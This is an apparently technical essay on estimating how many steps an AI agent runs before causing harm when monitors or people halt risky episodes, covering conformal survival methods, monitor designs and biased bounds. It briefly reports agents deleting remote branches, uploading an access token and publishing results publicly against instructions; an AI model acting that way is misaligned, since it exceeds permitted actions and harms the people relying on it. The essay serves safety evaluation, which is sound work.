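# Informative censoring when oversight halts risky AI agent episodes

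## Time to harm, halted episodes and conformal lower bounds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, reading files, running commands and checking the results as it goes. Some steps do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's incident log: one agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. An evaluator deciding how long to leave an agent unattended wants a cautious estimate of how many steps it will take before it causes harm, such as "at least 40 steps, nine times out of ten".

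Statisticians have long used survival analysis to study the time until an event, mostly for patients and machines. The standard complication is censoring, where observation ends before the event, for example because a patient moves away or the trial closes. We then know only that the event had not happened yet. Agent episodes can also be censored because a monitor or a person stops the agent when its behaviour looks dangerous. The missing harm times then belong mostly to the riskiest runs, so a method that treats them as missing by chance will tend to make the agent look safer than it is.

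### Notation

An episode is one run of an agent on one task. The time to harm, T, is the step at which the episode would first cause a defined harm if nobody halted it. The halting time, C, is the step at which a monitor or a person stops the episode before it ends by itself. In the general theory, C is whatever cuts observation short, so a step budget counts as well. The evaluator never sees both T and C. The log records the observed time, min(T, C), and an event indicator that equals 1 if T ≤ C and 0 otherwise. If harm would have come at step 70 and a monitor stops the run at step 30, the log holds 30 and the indicator 0, and the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 30.

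*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses the same notation for agents, but to put upper bounds on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed. It also sets T to infinity when the agent never succeeds. That convention suits harm even better, since most episodes would never cause any.

X stands for the covariates, the facts on record before the episode begins, such as the model's name, the task description and the agent's permissions. A lower prediction bound L(X) is a number that the evaluator computes from X in advance and that satisfies

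P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the tolerated error rate, often 0.1. This is the criterion that Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, set for patients' survival times. The true probability that harm comes before the bound is its miscoverage. A bound whose miscoverage exceeds α is anticonservative: it credits the agent with more safety than there is. A low bound can have two causes, as Candès and his co-authors point out, either a high risk or a shortage of data on similar cases, and in both the sensible reaction is to pay attention.

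### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any predictive model, even a bad one. The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose for now that nobody halts any episodes, so the evaluator knows T for every past episode.

1. Divide the past episodes into two groups, and fit a model on one group that predicts the time to harm from X.
2. Use the other group, the calibration episodes, to see how wrong the model is. Give each one a score equal to the predicted time minus the true time. A large score means that harm came much sooner than the model predicted. (An episode that never causes harm scores minus infinity, which is no obstacle, because only the order of the scores matters.)
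3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, that is the 90th.
4. For a new episode, subtract this score from the model's prediction. If the model predicts 80 steps and the 90th score is 35, the bound is 45.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new episode's score among the 99 old ones. If the new episode comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks, so with probability at least 90% it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score. The score is the predicted time minus T, so if it is at most 35, T is at least the predicted time minus 35, which is the bound.

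The guarantee requires only that the old and new episodes be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. It doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the distribution of harm times, and a poor model makes the bound uselessly low but not invalid. Exchangeability fails when the developer ships a new version of the agent or when users start giving it harder tasks. The guarantee is also an average over episodes, so a bound with 90% coverage overall may have 97% coverage on routine edits and 60% on work with live databases.

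Conformal lower bounds require a score for every calibration episode, and computing that score requires the time to harm T, which is not observed in a halted episode. Candès et al. address this by assuming conditionally independent censoring (T is independent of the censoring time C given the covariates X) and reweighting the episodes that were not halted early. They call the assumption strong and leave informative censoring, where T and C remain dependent given X, to future research.

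### Three ways to end without harm

An agent's episode can end harmlessly in three ways, which logs often combine. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing the task. None of the 102 reported all the fields needed to estimate how the different endings compete.

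When an agent completes its task and no harm has occurred, T is infinite and no data are missing, because the evaluator has seen the whole episode. The same is true when the agent stops on its own because it judges the task infeasible or hands it over to a human. Bouke treats such safe stopping as a separate ending, which is right for studying agents' judgement, but it is equivalent to completion when measuring the time to harm.

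A step budget that the evaluator sets in advance hides what would have happened later, but this is harmless because the limit doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes of a patience test in which an agent could, at each of 20 steps, either wait for a larger reward or claim a smaller one and end the episode. The agent claimed the smaller reward in 14,025 episodes. Nearly all the others reached the 20-step limit, so the researchers cannot know how much longer the agent would have held out. But the cut-off C is 20 in every episode, so it carries no information about whether an agent was about to give in or would have waited forever.

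A halt is different because C depends on what the agent does. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) make the same distinction in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. Fixed step budgets and fixed compute budgets satisfy their independence assumption, but adaptive stopping by a monitor violates it, because the monitor stops a run when failure looks likely. Their claim about compute seems safe only if T is also measured in compute. A fixed token allowance runs out at an earlier step in a wordy episode, and wordy episodes may well be riskier. Bouke likewise requires a horizon fixed by the design rather than a stop that depends on the trajectory. By that test, a budget that an operator extends for runs that are going well is a kind of halt, because it depends on the trajectory too.

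According to *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026), informative censoring usually arises from a latent factor that affects both the censoring time and the event time. With a halted agent, the place to look for that factor is fairly clearly the episode itself. The monitor reacts to events during the episode, such as an odd command at step 14 or a search for credentials at step 22. These are signs that harm is near, but X cannot contain them because it contains only what the evaluator knew before the start.

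The method of Candès and his co-authors also assumes that the censoring time C is known for every case, including those where the event came first. This holds when C is a budget, but not when it depends on a monitor. If an agent does harm at step 12, the log doesn't show when the monitor would have stepped in.

### How developers halt agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. When these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes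 that the alarm is false.

The default in doubtful cases is therefore to stop, so some of the halted runs were harmless. Halts can also come late. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes, so a pause could come an hour after the behaviour that prompted it. An agent can take many steps in that time, so some dangerous episodes will reach harm before the halt. The evaluator observes T only for these episodes.

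OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a long-running model that OpenAI tested internally. The monitor reviews the whole trajectory, can pause the session and alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Such a pause counts as a halt only if nobody resumes the run. If users judge well, they resume the harmless episodes and leave the dangerous ones stopped, so halting is more strongly associated with danger than it would be if it depended on the monitor's alarms alone.

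Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rule that is almost a formula for C. In its automatic mode a classifier checks potentially risky actions before they run. A blocked action does not end the episode, because the agent gets the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the model and calls a human, or terminates the process if the session is running with nobody there to ask. The halting time is thus a count of the agent's own attempts at things the classifier considers dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the same two counts now return the user to approving actions by hand. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, so a handover to a person will perhaps often let the episode run on. (Neither the people nor the classifier catch everything.)

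Humans interrupt agents for more varied reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Claude classified the reasons for interruption, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

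When a user stops an agent because she already has what she wanted, the evaluator learns almost nothing about danger from the halt. Halts to correct the agent are harder to interpret, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also be about to do harm, such as deleting the wrong folder. Logs are therefore much more useful when they record the reason for each halt as well as the time.

### What T takes for granted

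For a halted episode, T is a counterfactual, the step at which harm would have occurred had the run continued. T is meaningful only if the run would have continued with the same tools, permissions and surroundings. Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest a nearly direct check for their own problem, in which an employee stops an agent before it succeeds. The organisation can continue the stopped run in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and count the remaining steps. A sandbox would be less faithful for harm, because it leaves out the live systems and real customers that the harm would have reached.

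The definition also assumes that oversight did not affect the agent's behavior before the halt. Claude Code's automatic mode violates this assumption, because the agent tries another route after a denial and the episode then differs from the one that would have occurred without monitoring. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one denial. An evaluator could define T as the time to harm under a monitor that blocks and warns but never ends the run, or as the time to harm with no monitor at all. Logs from monitored runs give no direct evidence about the second. Both are legitimate targets, but a bound on one is not a bound on the other. Bouke raises the same difficulty for budgets. An agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently, so an estimate made at one budget is valid for that budget but does not carry over to another.

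Harm may already be under way when an episode is halted. OpenAI's long-running model was instructed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it also published them in a public code repository. The company quickly closed the submission, but by then several people in a public competition had seen it and used its method, and a string of record-setting entries later cited it. Nothing terrible came of this, but a leaked password would have spread the same way. If T marks the step that caused the harm, such an episode counts as a harm at that step, however quickly someone stopped it. In a log that ends at the halt, it will appear as a halt without harm, so the evaluator has to keep watching for effects for some time after the halt.

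### A thousand invented episodes

The following example uses invented numbers and leaves these complications out. It covers the first 50 steps of 1,000 episodes. Without any halts, 100 of the episodes would cause harm within those steps and 900 would not. A monitor halts 90 of the 100 before they cause harm, and it also halts 45 of the 900.

| | Harm by step 50 if never halted | No harm by step 50 | Total |
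|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not halted | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true 50-step risk is 10%, so a claim of 50 steps without harm (L = 51, in the notation above) has a miscoverage of exactly 10%. That is just acceptable at α = 0.1 and anticonservative at α = 0.05. The evaluator, however, does not have this table, only a record of 135 halts, 10 harms and 855 clean episodes, and cannot tell from it that 90 of the halted episodes were heading for harm and 45 were not. The monitor is good, since two-thirds of the episodes it halted were heading for harm, against just over 1% of the others. A better monitor would leave the evaluator even less evidence about harm, and if it had caught all 100 harmful episodes, the record would contain no harms.

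An evaluator with such a record can take one of five positions on the 135 halts.

- Recorded information makes halting ignorable: given enough data on what prompted the halts, T and C are independent, and censoring weights let the unhalted episodes stand for the halted ones.
- A halt is an outcome in its own right, a competing event that prevents the harm, and the evaluator should estimate how often harm occurs with the monitor in place.
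- Every halt should count as a harm at the step where it came, which is safe whatever the monitor was reacting to and may give a very low bound.
- The influence of danger on halting should be bounded, by assuming a limit Γ on how strongly the unseen T can change the odds of a halt and reporting the lowest bound that the limit allows.
- The dependence should be modelled directly, with a joint distribution for T and C that the evaluator fits to the record.

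## The view that recorded information makes halting ignorable

An automated monitor can react only to the data it receives, so if the developer saves those data, the record contains everything that could have influenced a halt. Two episodes with identical logs up to step 30 would then have the same chance of being halted at step 30, even if one was about to cause damage and the other never would. Halts would still occur mostly in dangerous episodes, but only because of recorded facts, which an evaluator can correct for.

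This argument is stronger for halts by a monitor than for patients dropping out of a trial. A trial statistician has to guess why patients left, but an evaluator can rerun the monitor on a saved transcript. If the monitor is a language model whose verdicts vary, she can run it 100 times, and if 80 runs result in a halt, the probability of a halt was about 0.8. If the halts depend only on a suspicion score, she needs only a record of that score at each step, not the raw data. Candès and colleagues point out that even in medicine the censoring process is usually far better understood than the survival times, because censoring in a randomised trial often depends only on the site.

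### Conformalized survival analysis

If the evaluator knows the halting time C for every past episode, the method of Candès and his co-authors works as follows.

1. Divide the past episodes into a training group and a calibration group. On the training group, fit a model that predicts a low quantile of T from X (for α = 0.1, the step by which 10% of such episodes cause harm). Choose a cutoff c₀, and estimate P(C ≥ c₀ | X), the probability that the monitor would not step in before c₀.
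2. Discard the calibration episodes with C < c₀. In each of the others the evaluator knows min(T, c₀), because either she saw harm before c₀ or there was none, in which case the value is c₀.
3. Give each remaining episode a score, the predicted quantile minus min(T, c₀).
4. Give it a weight of 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X).
5. Find the weighted conformal quantile, which is the smallest score at which the episodes with that score or a lower one hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new episode's own weight, placed at a score of plus infinity because its outcome is unknown.
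6. Subtract this quantile from the new episode's prediction, and cut the result down to c₀ if it is larger.

The result is a bound on min(T, c₀), and since T is never smaller than that, it is also a bound on T.

The weights restore the original mix of tasks. Suppose the calibration group has 100 routine edits and 100 database tasks, and that 90 of the edits but only 45 of the database tasks have C ≥ 50. With c₀ = 50, each remaining edit gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each remaining database task a weight of 1/0.45, so both groups again count as 100. The infinite score in step 5 is a precaution for new episodes of a kind that the monitor nearly always halts early. The weight of such an episode may exceed a fraction α of the total weight, and the bound then falls to the lowest possible value.

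Conditional independence enters at one point, when the evaluator lets the remaining episodes speak for the discarded ones with the same X:

P(min(T, c₀) ≥ t | X, C ≥ c₀) = P(min(T, c₀) ≥ t | X).

For database tasks, this view implies that the 55 runs the monitor stopped would, if allowed to continue, have caused harm at the same times, on average, as the 45 it left alone. That is false if the monitor is any good, because it will have stopped the more dangerous runs. The weights can correct the proportion of database tasks, but not the proportion of dangerous runs among them.

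### Double robustness and what it protects against

The evaluator has to estimate both the halting probabilities and the quantiles of T. Candès et al. prove that one good estimate is enough, a property called double robustness. As the training and calibration groups grow, the coverage approaches at least 1 − α if the estimated weights converge on average to the true ones. It also does so if the estimated quantile of min(T, c₀) converges to the true one, given a mild condition on how T is distributed near that quantile. With accurate quantiles the coverage is also roughly right for each value of X, and not only on average. Either way the weights must not be too extreme. (Formally, 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X), raised to some power above 1, must have a finite mean, and so must its estimate.)

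The theorem covers bad estimates, but it assumes conditional independence. Suppose an evaluator has the exact 10% quantile of T for every kind of task, so her uncorrected predictions are already ideal bounds. The monitor has removed many of the dangerous runs, so harm comes before the prediction in fewer than 10% of the remaining calibration episodes. The weighted quantile of the scores then tends to be negative, and subtracting it raises the bound above its correct value. Calibration, which was supposed to guarantee coverage, thus makes her bounds anticonservative.

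The simulations in the paper don't test this, because C was drawn from an exponential distribution independent of both X and T. Candès and his co-authors generated 200 data sets in each of four settings, with either one covariate or 100 and with noise that was either constant or varied with X. Each data set had 3,000 training points, half for fitting and half for calibration, and 3,000 test points. The target was 90% coverage, which was easy to check because the simulation supplied the true T. The conformal bounds came very close to 90% in all four settings. The Cox model, the standard regression in survival analysis, fell short in most cases, as did several other established methods. The simulations are therefore good evidence that conformal calibration can correct the coverage of a poor survival model, but they provide no evidence about censoring that depends on danger.

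They also applied the method to 14,861 people in the UK Biobank who had tested positive for COVID-19, of whom 484 died of it, with c₀ at 14 days and a target of 99%. The true coverage is unknown for real patients, but the data give a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the share of patients whose observed time reached the bound, and the upper limit is one minus the share who were observed to die before it. Both limits were close to 99%, presumably because few patients had tested positive in the two weeks before the data closed. In the 1,000-episode example, the same limits for the claim of 50 steps without harm are 85.5% and 99%, so the claim's true coverage could be well below 90% or far above it.

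### When the halting time is unknown

Later papers relax some of these requirements. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) lets the cutoff c₀ vary with X. A low cutoff makes the bounds needlessly short, while a high one leaves few cases, and those have very large weights. Sometimes no single value works. If the monitor tends to halt database tasks early and routine edits late, a late cutoff discards most of the database tasks, and an early one gives short bounds for edits that could have had long ones. In a simulation with 2,000 cases per data set, the adaptive bounds had almost exactly the target coverage and were higher than those with a fixed cutoff. The method still needs C for every case.

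This is a problem because C is unknown when harm comes first. The evaluator can't keep only the episodes where she saw C, because those are the ones with T > C, and selecting them distorts the distribution of T. Candès et al. observe that if the event isn't death, researchers can keep following the patient and see when censoring would have come. An evaluator can likewise let an agent carry on after a harm and record when the monitor steps in, but the harm may well change that time. Suppose the agent deletes a code branch at step 12 and the monitor steps in at step 13 because of the deletion. Then C = 13, and with c₀ = 50 the evaluator discards the episode. A monitor that reacts promptly to harm would remove the harms from the calibration group in this way.

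Sesia and Svetnik (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, fill in the missing censoring times instead. They fit a model of C given X, treating censoring as the event of interest, and use it to supply C for each case in which the event came first. They then apply the weighted calibration as if every C were known. Their bounds are doubly robust in large samples. For an agent, the supplied value would reflect when the monitor usually halts that kind of task, rather than how it would have responded to that particular run.

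Another solution needs only the event indicator. In *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) calibrate on the cases in which they saw the event, weighted by one over the probability of seeing it given X. A refinement adds some censored cases where this makes the bound less conservative. The method errs on the safe side because an estimate based on the visible cases exaggerates the share of early events. Under conditional independence, early events are more likely to be seen than late ones because censoring has had less time to occur.

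A good monitor reverses this. In the 1,000-episode example, if clean episodes count as fully observed, the evaluator knows the outcome of 86.5% of all episodes but only 10% of those that would cause harm by step 50. Because early harms are now the hardest events to observe, the estimate that was meant to be too cautious will be too optimistic.

Si and Qiu (2025), in *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data*, estimate the coverage of a candidate bound directly. They start from the coverage the fitted survival model implies, correct it with the calibration data, and allow a margin for sampling error before accepting the bound. They also address positivity, noting that if every case of some type is censored before a given time, the data don't contain enough information about events up to that time. They therefore cap each bound at the time when they estimate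 that only one case in 1,000 of that type would still be uncensored.

The strength of the guarantee varies too. In *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026) aim for an exact guarantee, whereas earlier methods for such data guaranteed only adequate coverage for most data sets. These differences do not make a halt less informative. Gui, Sesia, Davidov and their co-authors all assume that T and C are independent given X, and Si and Qiu assume the same up to the longest time their bound may reach.

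### Halts that depend on the log

The argument at the start of this section relied on the log of the whole episode, but the X in all these methods includes only information available by the first step. Using the full log for prediction doesn't by itself solve this problem. Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, uses patients' full histories, such as their moves in and out of hospital. Mao shows that a prediction can be settled before the outcome is known. This applies to agents too. If the prediction is that an agent will run safely for at least 50 steps, a halt at step 60 doesn't prevent the evaluator from checking it. The histories also help predict how the unsettled cases would have ended. But Mao assumes that censoring is independent of the history given the baseline covariates, and a monitor that responds to the agent's commands directly violates that assumption.

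*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that, among cases still under observation at time t, the chance of censoring at that moment depends on what has been recorded up to t and not on anything later, including T. This formalizes the claim about monitors. The paper mostly studies predictions for patients who have already survived for some time, but the prediction time can be zero. An evaluator, who needs a bound before the episode starts, could then compute it from X alone and use the logs of past episodes only for the censoring weights.

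She calculates those weights by estimating, at each step, the probability of a halt given the log so far. The probability that an episode remains unhalted is the product of its probabilities of avoiding a halt at each step, and its weight is one divided by that product. If an episode had three suspicious steps, at which the monitor halts similar runs 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, its probability of remaining unhalted was 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, and its weight is about 3.6. The episode represents itself and, on average, about 2.6 similar runs that the monitor halted.

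Wang and her co-authors compared the history-aware method with one that used only baseline covariates, in simulations where censoring depended on changing covariates and removed between 32% and 54% of the event times. They ran 200 replications with 1,000 cases each. The history-aware intervals had close to the target coverage of 90%. The baseline method missed the target even for predictions made at the start, and a version of it restricted to survivors fell below 90% at every prediction time in one of the two main setups. This is direct evidence that baseline covariates are not enough when censoring depends on later events. The history-aware method's coverage could also fall below the target when the researchers gave it the wrong kind of censoring model. A doubly robust version was less affected by this, but its intervals were wider.

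They then used data on 929 patients with colon cancer and 312 with a liver disease. Over half of the patients were censored, so they had to use censoring weights to estimate the coverage as well. The good results on these data therefore depend on the same assumption as the method.

The correction works perfectly in the 1,000-episode example if the log contains the right information. Suppose the monitor flags all 100 episodes that would cause harm, always before any harm occurs, and 50 of the others. It halts nine out of ten flagged episodes, and which ones it halts is unrelated to whether they would cause harm. This produces exactly the counts in the original table.

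| | Episodes | Halted | Harm, not halted | No harm, not halted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 135 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 850 | 0 | 0 | 850 | 1 |

An evaluator who ignores the flag sees 10 harms in 865 unhalted episodes, a risk of 1.2%. If the evaluator instead uses the flag to weight the episodes, the 10 harms count as 100, the five clean flagged episodes count as 50, and the 850 others count once each. The weighted risk is 100 in 1,000, which matches the true risk of 10%.

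### Independence or positivity

That example depends on the 15 flagged episodes that the monitor let through. Suppose instead that the monitor has a fixed threshold and halts all 135 episodes it flags, 90 of which are heading for harm. The totals are the same as before, and the log again contains the reason for every halt. Independence holds trivially because, once the flag is known, T cannot affect whether an episode is halted. But no flagged episode continued, so the weight for flagged episodes would be one over zero. The 865 unflagged episodes each get a weight of 1, and the estimated risk is again 1.2%. That is correct for unflagged episodes, but the evaluator wanted the risk across all episodes, and the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 135 harms among the flagged ones.

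The information that makes halting independent of danger also makes it predictable, and if halting is fully predictable, the evaluator has no comparable unhalted episodes to learn from. If she uses only X, she usually has some, because some database tasks get past step 50 and others don't, but they are safer than the halted episodes they are supposed to represent. If she uses the full log, she may have none. Wang et al. require the probability of seeing the event, given its time and the full history, to stay above some positive number η, and they list this requirement as a limitation of the method.

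A real system can easily fail this test, as Claude Code's automatic mode does. Every halt can be fully explained from the logged denials, but an unattended session always halts at the third consecutive denial, so these sessions can't show what the agent would have done next.

A small chance that a flagged episode continues is not much better than none. If the monitor halts nine in ten flagged episodes, typically between 7 and 13 harmful ones will get through, and the estimated risk will be between 7% and 13%. If it halts 99 in 100, only one harmful episode gets through on average, and there is a 37% chance that none does, in which case the estimated risk is zero. The coverage theorem of Wang and her co-authors has the same weakness. The guaranteed coverage falls below 1 − α by an amount that includes the error in the estimated censoring probabilities divided by η². With η = 0.1, an error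 of 0.001 could lower coverage by as much as 10 percentage points. The loss may be smaller in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

An evaluator could try a coarser log as a compromise. If the monitor halts at a score of 0.9, she could record only whether the score exceeded 0.7. This restores positivity because some episodes above 0.7 will have continued, but those all scored below 0.9 and were presumably less dangerous than the ones the monitor stopped. She could also fit a curve relating the score to the risk of harm below 0.9 and extend it upwards. This is reasonable if the curve is smooth, but no data above 0.9 can confirm that it is. Double robustness doesn't help either, because the theorem of Candès et al. limits the size of the weights even when the model of harm is correct.

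The evaluator needs variation in halting that is unrelated to danger. Some may arise by accident. A language-model monitor may give different verdicts on the same transcript, or a developer may raise the halting threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, so that episodes scoring 0.85 stop in March but continue in April. But a monitor that gives inconsistent verdicts on an ambiguous command may halt an obvious theft of credentials every time, so accidental variation is likely to be scarcest where the danger is greatest. A threshold change also helps only if the agent and its tasks stayed the same. A developer could create the variation deliberately by halting some flagged runs at random, but some dangerous runs would then continue.

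### Human overseers

Human reviewers are less consistent than a fixed threshold. One reviewer stops a run that another would let continue, and the same reviewer may be stricter in the morning than at the end of a shift. This variation helps with positivity, because for almost any log, reviewers will sometimes halt the run and sometimes let it continue.

Independence is much harder to defend, since reviewers act on impressions that nobody writes down. A reviewer may stop an agent because its plan reads oddly, or because she knows that the folder it has opened belongs to the payroll team. If her instincts are good, the halted runs are more dangerous than unhalted runs with identical logs. Asking her to record why she stopped a run doesn't solve the problem, because a covariate has to exist for the unhalted runs too. She would have to rate her suspicion of every run she watches before deciding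 whether to stop it. Even then, if she always stops the runs she rates most suspicious, she is applying a fixed threshold, and there are no unhalted runs with the same ratings to compare them with.

Many real systems combine the two, as when OpenAI's staff or users let a flagged run continue. People chose these runs because they seemed harmless, so the runs don't supply the variation that the weights require. If an evaluator gives each one a weight of 10, she counts the safest flagged episodes ten times and treats them as evidence about the episodes that people thought too dangerous to resume.

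### The price of a lower cutoff

Candès and his co-authors respond to the concern about positivity by pointing out that the evaluator chooses c₀, whereas researchers in most causal problems have to hope that comparable cases exist. A sufficiently low c₀ always keeps the weights from growing too large, because few episodes stop in the first few steps and nearly all remain available for comparison. A low c₀ also makes independence less important, though their paper doesn't discuss this. If the monitor halts only 5 of 1,000 episodes before step 10, those five can change the 10-step risk by at most half a percentage point, whatever they were about to do.

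The drawback is that the bound can never exceed c₀. If c₀ is 10, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can work unattended for 50 steps learns at most that it can work for 10. With a fixed threshold and the full log, strict positivity requires a c₀ no later than the earliest possible halt. Under Claude Code's rule, an unattended session could end at the third action, which would leave a valid but useless guarantee of three steps. Gui and his co-authors' varying cutoff reduces the problem, since it can be low for database work and high for routine edits, but the bounds are then shortest for the tasks where the evaluator most needs to know how long the agent is safe.

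Candès et al. recommend choosing c₀ by trying several values on part of the training data and keeping the one that gives the highest bounds on average. This is sensible when censoring is independent of T given X, because all the candidates are then valid. But if dangerous runs are more likely to be halted even given X, a later cutoff removes more of them and makes the remaining runs look safer, so the rule will tend to favour a cutoff at which the bounds are too high. An evaluator who relies on recorded information should therefore fix c₀ in advance, using the number of early halts and the size of the weights, and accept the shorter bound.

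## How far the bounds err when halting follows danger

In the 1,000-episode example, the 50-step risk estimated from the unhalted episodes alone is 10/865, or 1.16%, but the true risk is 10%. An evaluator who trusts that estimate will claim 50 steps without harm even at α = 0.02, and harm will occur within those steps in 10% of episodes, five times the rate she promised.

Allowing for sampling error would hardly help. With 10 harms in 865 episodes, the upper 95% confidence limit for the risk is about 2%, only a fifth of the true risk. A hundred times as much data would just narrow the interval around 1.16%.

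The size of the error depends on what share of the would-be harms the monitor halts and how early it halts them. The calculations below apply standard survival analysis to invented numbers and are not published findings about agents.

### Halts just before the harm

Suppose a monitor halts a fraction r of all would-be harms (its recall), each just before it occurs, and its false alarms are independent of T. Let S(t) be the probability that an episode would get past step t without harm if nobody halted it. Let h(t) be the hazard, the probability of harm at step t if none has occurred earlier.

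The standard estimate of S(t) from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each step up to t, the evaluator calculates the share of running episodes that pass the step without harm, then multiplies these shares together. If 1,000 episodes are running at step 1 and one causes harm, the first share is 0.999. If 900 are running at step 2 and none causes harm, the second share is 1. A halted episode counts until its halt and then drops out. If censoring is independent, the estimate is close to S(t) in large samples, because the episodes still running at each step are a fair sample of all those that would have got that far if none had been halted.

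With this monitor the estimate goes wrong in the following way.

1. Of the episodes still running at step t, a share h(t) is about to cause harm.
2. The monitor halts a fraction r of these, so the log shows harm in a share (1 − r)h(t).
3. The episodes that carry on are still a fair sample of those that would have got past step t. The monitor removed only runs that were about to end in harm anyway, plus an arbitrary selection of others.
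4. The estimated hazard is therefore too small by the same factor, 1 − r, at every step. When the hazards are small, S(t) is roughly e raised to minus their sum, so the estimate settles at S(t)^(1−r) instead of S(t).

In the 1,000-episode example, S(50) = 0.9 and r = 0.9, so the estimate is 0.9^0.1 = 0.9895, a risk of 1.05%. This is slightly below 1.16% because the halted episodes now count as safe running time until the halt.

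The evaluator puts her bound where the estimate falls to 1 − α. At that step S(t)^(1−r) = 1 − α, so the true survival probability is (1 − α)^(1/(1−r)), and

true miscoverage = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(1−r)).

| Share of would-be harms halted (r) | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 23% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 40% | 9.6% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 64% | 18% |

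For small α the formula is close to α/(1 − r), so halving the share of harms that the monitor misses roughly doubles the miscoverage. If a developer replaces a monitor that catches half of all harms with one that catches nine in ten, the miscoverage of a nominal 5% bound rises from about 10% to about 40%. The agent is the same, but anyone who reads only the log will conclude that it has become safer.

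These figures apply only if enough episodes would cause harm within the horizon of the data. A bound can't go beyond that horizon, so its miscoverage can't exceed the total risk within it. In the 1,000-episode example, the formula gives 65% at α = 0.1, but the true miscoverage is 10%, because only 10% of episodes would cause harm in the 50 steps that the data cover. For an agent that rarely does harm, the bound will usually sit at the horizon whatever α the evaluator picks. The main concern is then strict levels, where the cap may do little to limit the error. With r = 0.9, a 99% bound has a miscoverage of 9.6% instead of the nominal 1%, and this is still below the 10% cap.

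The assumption about false alarms probably makes the formula understate the error. A monitor that halts a run at step 30 "by mistake" may have detected a real problem, such as the agent's tendency to ignore instructions, which would have led to harm at step 300. Removing such runs makes the remaining ones look even safer.

### Early halts on an unrecorded risk type

Many monitors react well before any harm, to signs that a run is of a dangerous kind. Suppose that 20% of episodes are risky, with a harm hazard of 0.1 per step, and that the monitor halts them at a rate of 0.4 per step. The other 80% have a hazard of 0.001 and the monitor leaves them alone. Nobody records which type an episode is. (The arithmetic treats steps as continuous time.)

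If nobody halted anything, the survival probability would be

S(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t) + 0.8e^(−0.001t),

which falls to 0.9 at about 6.4 steps. That is the correct bound at α = 0.1.

The monitor halts risky episodes four times as fast as they cause harm, so out of 1,000 episodes it halts about 160 of the 200 risky ones and the other 40 cause harm, nearly all within the first 10 steps. After that, almost all the remaining episodes are among the 800 safe ones. The evaluator's Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk is about 5% at step 10, when the true figure is 13%. It then rises by roughly a tenth of a percentage point per step and reaches 10% at about step 61. Without the monitor, about 247 of the 1,000 episodes would have caused harm by then, including practically all of the risky ones and 47 of the others. The bound is therefore nearly ten times too long, and its miscoverage is about 25%.

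Within each type, halting is independent of T, so an evaluator who recorded the type would avoid this problem. She could also report separate bounds of about one step for the risky type and 105 steps for the rest.

The formula behind the figure of 61 comes from *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (1983). In it, Slud and Rubinstein worked out what the Kaplan–Meier estimate converges to when a population mixes groups with different rates of death and censoring. They tried many mixtures and found significant errors only where censoring was heavy and its rate rose or fell with the death rate. One mixture had five equal-sized groups with death rates of 1 to 5 and censoring rates twice as high, so 67% of cases were censored. When true survival was 50%, 40% and 20%, the estimate was 55.7%, 48.0% and 31.2%.

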